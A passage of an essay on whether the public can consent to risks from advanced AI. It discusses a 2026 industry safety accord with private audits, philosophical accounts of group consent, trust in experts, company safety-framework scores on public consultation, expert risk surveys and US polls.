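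Under the accord, a developer could hire any of the auditors in the table above, and the auditor's report goes to a committee of the developer's own board. As Mascellino describes the four layers, none of them entitles the public to read the report. A conscientious board might use it to make a model much safer, but outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for what the auditor found.

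A promise that no one enforces still has some value. The companies have now made an explicit commitment, so on Hawley's account of trust, people can reasonably distrust a company that they don't expect to keep it. The FTC has treated broken promises to consumers as deceptive in other industries and could in principle do the same here. However, when Trump listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

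Trump also told reporters that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Officials with access to the companies' evidence could provide a check that the companies don't pay for.

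But the government also has a stake. At the signing, Trump praised the executives for a technology he said would bring "unbelievable growth". The government's existing arrangements for reviewing frontier models are also secret. Three weeks before the accord, a group of advocates asked Trump in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June. As long as such reviews stay confidential, officials may learn whether a developer's claims are true, but the public will have to trust both the officials and the developer.

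## Whether a public can give consent at all

Even if the public had excellent evidence about a developer, each member couldn't refuse a risk the way a patient can refuse an operation. If enough residents vote for a chemical plant, it will also endanger the neighbours who voted against it.

A patient also gives a single answer, while a town's residents disagree. Some of the people in danger have no say. Children can't vote, people across a border elect someone else's government, and people who will be born while the plant is running don't exist yet. Advanced AI raises the same difficulties on a larger scale. A cyberattack by an American company's model could hurt someone in Nairobi as badly as someone in Ohio, but only the Ohioan can vote for the officials who oversee the company.

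Philosophers take three main positions. Some hold that only individuals can consent, so a public can't. Others hold that a majority, or its elected representatives, can authorise a risk for everyone. Still others think that consent is the wrong standard for groups, and that a group's decision should be judged by whether it was legitimate and fair.

### A veto for every resident

The case for individual consent starts from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists protection, autonomy, self-ownership and non-domination among the main arguments for requiring informed consent. All of these concern what others may do to a particular person, so one resident's enthusiasm for the plant doesn't permit the firm to endanger a neighbor.

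*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, a paper on public health policy, notes that strict libertarians reject any restriction on people who haven't agreed to it, however great the benefit. The paper treats every imposed cost as a restriction. If a risk of death counts as a cost, one person's refusal would be enough to stop the plant.

The main objection to requiring everyone's consent is that nothing would ever get built. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that requiring actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. Even if each resident of a town is 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is about 37% in a town of 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 in a town of 10,000. The same rule would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk and no driver has consent from all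 of them.

Some defenders of collective consent therefore give up the universal veto and give more say to people with more at stake. A family living beside the tank would have more say than someone who dislikes the look of the chimney. This is more workable, but unless the family's say amounts to a veto, the plant could still go ahead without the consent of people it might kill.

Another way to avoid the veto is to ask what people *would* agree to. This hypothetical consent can cover children and the unborn, who can't give actual consent. But a surgeon can't defend an operation by saying that the patient would have agreed if asked. Asking what future people could reasonably accept may be a good way to check that a decision treats them decently, though it doesn't mean they have given permission.

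### Majorities and their representatives

In 1689, John Locke wrote that a man's own consent to taxes meant the consent of the majority, given either by themselves or by representatives they had chosen. Several more recent philosophers have treated a majority's agreement as the whole group's, without much argument. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* finds this assumption in Richard Arneson, Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg, who were writing in the 1980s about when a law is paternalistic. Dworkin's example is adding fluoride to the water supply. Most people want it for the sake of their own teeth, so he says the policy isn't paternalistic towards the few who don't. Arneson says much the same about a law against duelling, which suits people who would accept a challenge but would rather not receive one.

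Arneson and Feinberg allow that such laws may still be unfair. But according to *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, none of the three seems to think that overruling the minority is in itself a moral obstacle. The paper endorses an objection by Norman Daniels, who says this ignores the libertarian view that the minority's autonomy is "a right, not a privilege so easily suspended at majority whim".

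Fluoride is also an easier case than the plant, because everyone who votes for it drinks the same water. Residents upwind of the plant could vote for the jobs and leave the danger to others.

The paper tests a rule under which a group consents if at least 70% of its members agree out of self-interest. In a group of 24 people, 20 are gambling addicts who want a ban on gambling for their own sake. Two others hardly ever gamble and support the ban to help the addicts, and two love gambling and oppose it. The group consents, since 20 out of 24 is 83%. If five more people join who hardly ever gamble and support the ban to help others, only 69% of the group agrees out of self-interest, so the group no longer consents, even though all the newcomers support the ban. The paper concludes that any acceptable rule has to consider people's motives and what they stand to gain or lose, as well as their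 numbers.

Elected representatives may have the authority to impose a policy on people who reject it, but that doesn't mean those people have consented. As the paper notes, patients couldn't decide one another's treatment by a democratic vote. The woman who let her brother sell her house had chosen him herself, whereas a resident who voted against the winning councillor didn't choose her, and the councillor doesn't represent foreigners at all. The council may well have the right to approve the plant, but calling that approval the residents' consent is misleading, because it would bind them whether or not they agreed.

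### Fairness in place of consent

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks attempts to apply informed consent to engineering, land-use planning and business have failed wherever a company deals with people as a group. Nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, such as whether it includes people five miles from a plant or fifty. Consent also gives each person a veto, which he considers unrealistic.

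Hansson's most important reason is that consent limits people to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. The firm asks the town to say yes or no to a large plant next to the school. The residents might have preferred a smaller tank, or a site beyond the hill, but nobody asked them while the plans were still open. Hansson wants the public to take part in the whole decision, including working out the alternatives. He still thinks consent may suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as customers and employees.

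This approach works better for people who can't speak for themselves. People not yet born can't be asked for permission, but a planning inquiry can consider how long the ground will stay contaminated after a leak.

Its weakness is that a fair decision can still expose people to a risk they have refused. Suppose the town holds an exemplary inquiry, listens to one family's objections, and then approves a plant 200 metres from their house. If the firm had a duty not to put the family's lives at serious risk, it is unclear why a good inquiry would release it from that duty.

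Someone who holds this view can reply that people only have a duty to avoid imposing risks unfairly, since a duty to impose no risk at all would rule out driving. That seems right for small risks that everyone both creates and bears. It is less convincing when a few people bear a large risk for other people's profit, which is the kind of case where a patient would most want a veto.

### Voters who can't follow the science

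A fair decision about a technical risk still has to rest on technical reasoning, which most voters can't assess. Anderson argues that this doesn't make such decisions undemocratic, provided that citizens can reliably tell which experts deserve trust and what those experts agree on. Voters need to recognise that trustworthy climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they don't need to understand how it does. Her checklist for judging experts is meant to help voters recognise such agreement. She admits that American public opinion on global warming doesn't match the scientific consensus, and suggests that democratic reforms of political debate might narrow the gap.

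The philosopher Robin McKenna thinks the problem is harder than Anderson supposes. Responsible policy follows the best available research, and legitimate policy needs broad public acceptance. When the public doesn't accept the research, the obvious remedy is to persuade it, but some ways of persuading people would be illegitimate.

McKenna's main example is "science marketing", the use of marketing methods to win acceptance for scientific claims. McKenna is less sure than its many critics that it interferes with people's ability to think for themselves. Marketing aimed at particular audiences, if used carefully, needn't stop people from learning to reason about science and may even help them, though McKenna doesn't claim this fully resolves the problem.

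McKenna discusses climate science, where the research is strong and the difficulty is getting people to believe it. The same methods would also work for a firm whose claims no outsider has checked. The Atomic Energy Commission's pamphlet about fallout was also marketing, and it would have been objectionable however much it respected its readers' ability to reason, because it misled them.

The relevant experts are all engineers at the firm, so they share a stake in the answer. They agree with one another and may be honest, but the townspeople can't reliably tell whether they are honest, so Anderson's condition isn't met. A vote by the town could still be legitimate, because Anderson offers one way for a technical policy to be legitimate and doesn't say that there are no others. But her argument can't be used to defend an approval that rests on the engineers' word.

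A vote to wait for an outside inspector is easier to defend, because it rests mainly on whether anyone independent has seen the designs, which laypeople can judge. But waiting has drawbacks too, and the firm may also be the town's main source of information about them.

### The firm's figure again

Under all three views of public consent, the town still depends on what the firm says. If every resident must consent, each has to know roughly how large the risk is, and they all get that figure from the firm. Giving people a say in proportion to their stake makes the town more dependent, because it would need the firm's figure even to decide how much each person's objection should count.

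Representatives are usually laypeople as well. If the councillors believe the firm's engineers and repeat what they say, the residents learn no more than they would from a guru's follower. Unlike a resident, though, councillors may be able to hire their own engineers, refuse permission until the firm opens its files, or ask a national regulator to inspect the plant. They may also have a stake of their own, since a new plant brings in taxes and they may want to announce the jobs before the next election. The residents then depend on two interested parties, one of which relies on the other.

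A fair inquiry can give everyone the same time to speak and still hear all its technical evidence from one side. But on this view, the lack of independent evidence is a fault in the procedure, so organisers can be required to correct it before anyone votes. For example, they could make the firm pay for experts whom the residents choose. People who take part early can also favour options that depend less on the firm's figure. A tank a tenth of the size would probably kill fewer people if it exploded, whether the yearly chance of an explosion is one in a thousand or one in a million.

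### Whether AI companies have asked

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it decides how much risk to accept. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI scored 0%, which means their frameworks mentioned neither. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums, not for consulting the public.

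The scores cover only the frameworks, so a company that scored zero may have consulted people in some other way. Some frameworks have also been revised since they were scored. Anthropic's score is for a version from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026. Still, if the public had a formal role in these decisions, the framework would probably mention it.

The frameworks also leave out much of what a public would need to know to consent. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For the deliberate misuse of its models, xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that clearly stated how probable such a disaster would have to be before it was unacceptable. On Dougherty's account, people can't validly consent to a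 risk without knowing its rough size, so even if these companies asked for the public's consent, their frameworks wouldn't contain enough information for people to give it.

The public could get estimates of AI risk from people other than the developers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the panel thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold. The estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and some of the experts, who answered anonymously, may hold jobs that give them a commercial or policy interest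 in AI.

The panel also judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, while developers and governing bodies were the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues warn that this mismatch distorts incentives. It also matters for fairness, because the people most at risk don't make the decisions.

### What the polls found

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

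Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported earlier that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

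Quinnipiac also found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if consent can rest on trust, developers can't claim that kind of consent from people who don't trust them. And 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so most people seem to want the kind of outside check that the town lacks.

People don't much trust their representatives on AI either. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. An elected government doesn't lose its authority because voters doubt it on one issue, but a politician who approved a dangerous system could hardly say that the public had knowingly left the decision to her.

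### Using, keeping quiet and answering questions

Using a chatbot may show that someone accepts certain risks to herself, such as getting a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that she accepts the risk of an engineered epidemic. She would face that risk whether or not she used the chatbot, so she can't refuse it by closing her account. She also can't accept it for her neighbours. A developer therefore can't cite the more than one billion people who use AI as evidence that the public has already agreed to that risk.

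Even people who could refuse may not be choosing freely. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, examine how people's relationship with whoever creates a risk affects their room to reflect. Their cases are consumers and workers exposed to nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles. An office worker whose employer tells her to use an AI system also has little room to reflect.

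Silence can be consent. If a chairman proposes moving a meeting to Thursday, asks for objections and hears none, everyone present has agreed. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know it will be taken that way, have a reasonable chance to object, and the consequences of objecting aren't too harmful. Nobody has given the public a date by which to object to advanced AI, or said what would happen if it objected, so its silence doesn't meet these conditions. The Atomic Energy Commission was similarly wrong to thank people in Nevada and Utah for their calm as though they had accepted the nuclear tests.

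Staying in a country isn't consent either. David Hume compared people who supposedly accept a government by not emigrating to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can't be said to accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Someone who objects to AI couldn't escape its risks even by emigrating, since a dangerous model could affect her in any country.

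Answering a poll doesn't give anyone permission, because pollsters ask people what they think, not whether they release a company from a duty. If 64% of AP-NORC's respondents had said the pace was about right, they still wouldn't have authorised anything, for themselves or for people who weren't polled. Those who said "too fast" didn't refuse anything in particular either, and many of them may want AI to continue more slowly. But if a developer claimed that Americans had willingly accepted the risks of the present pace, the polls would be good evidence against that claim.
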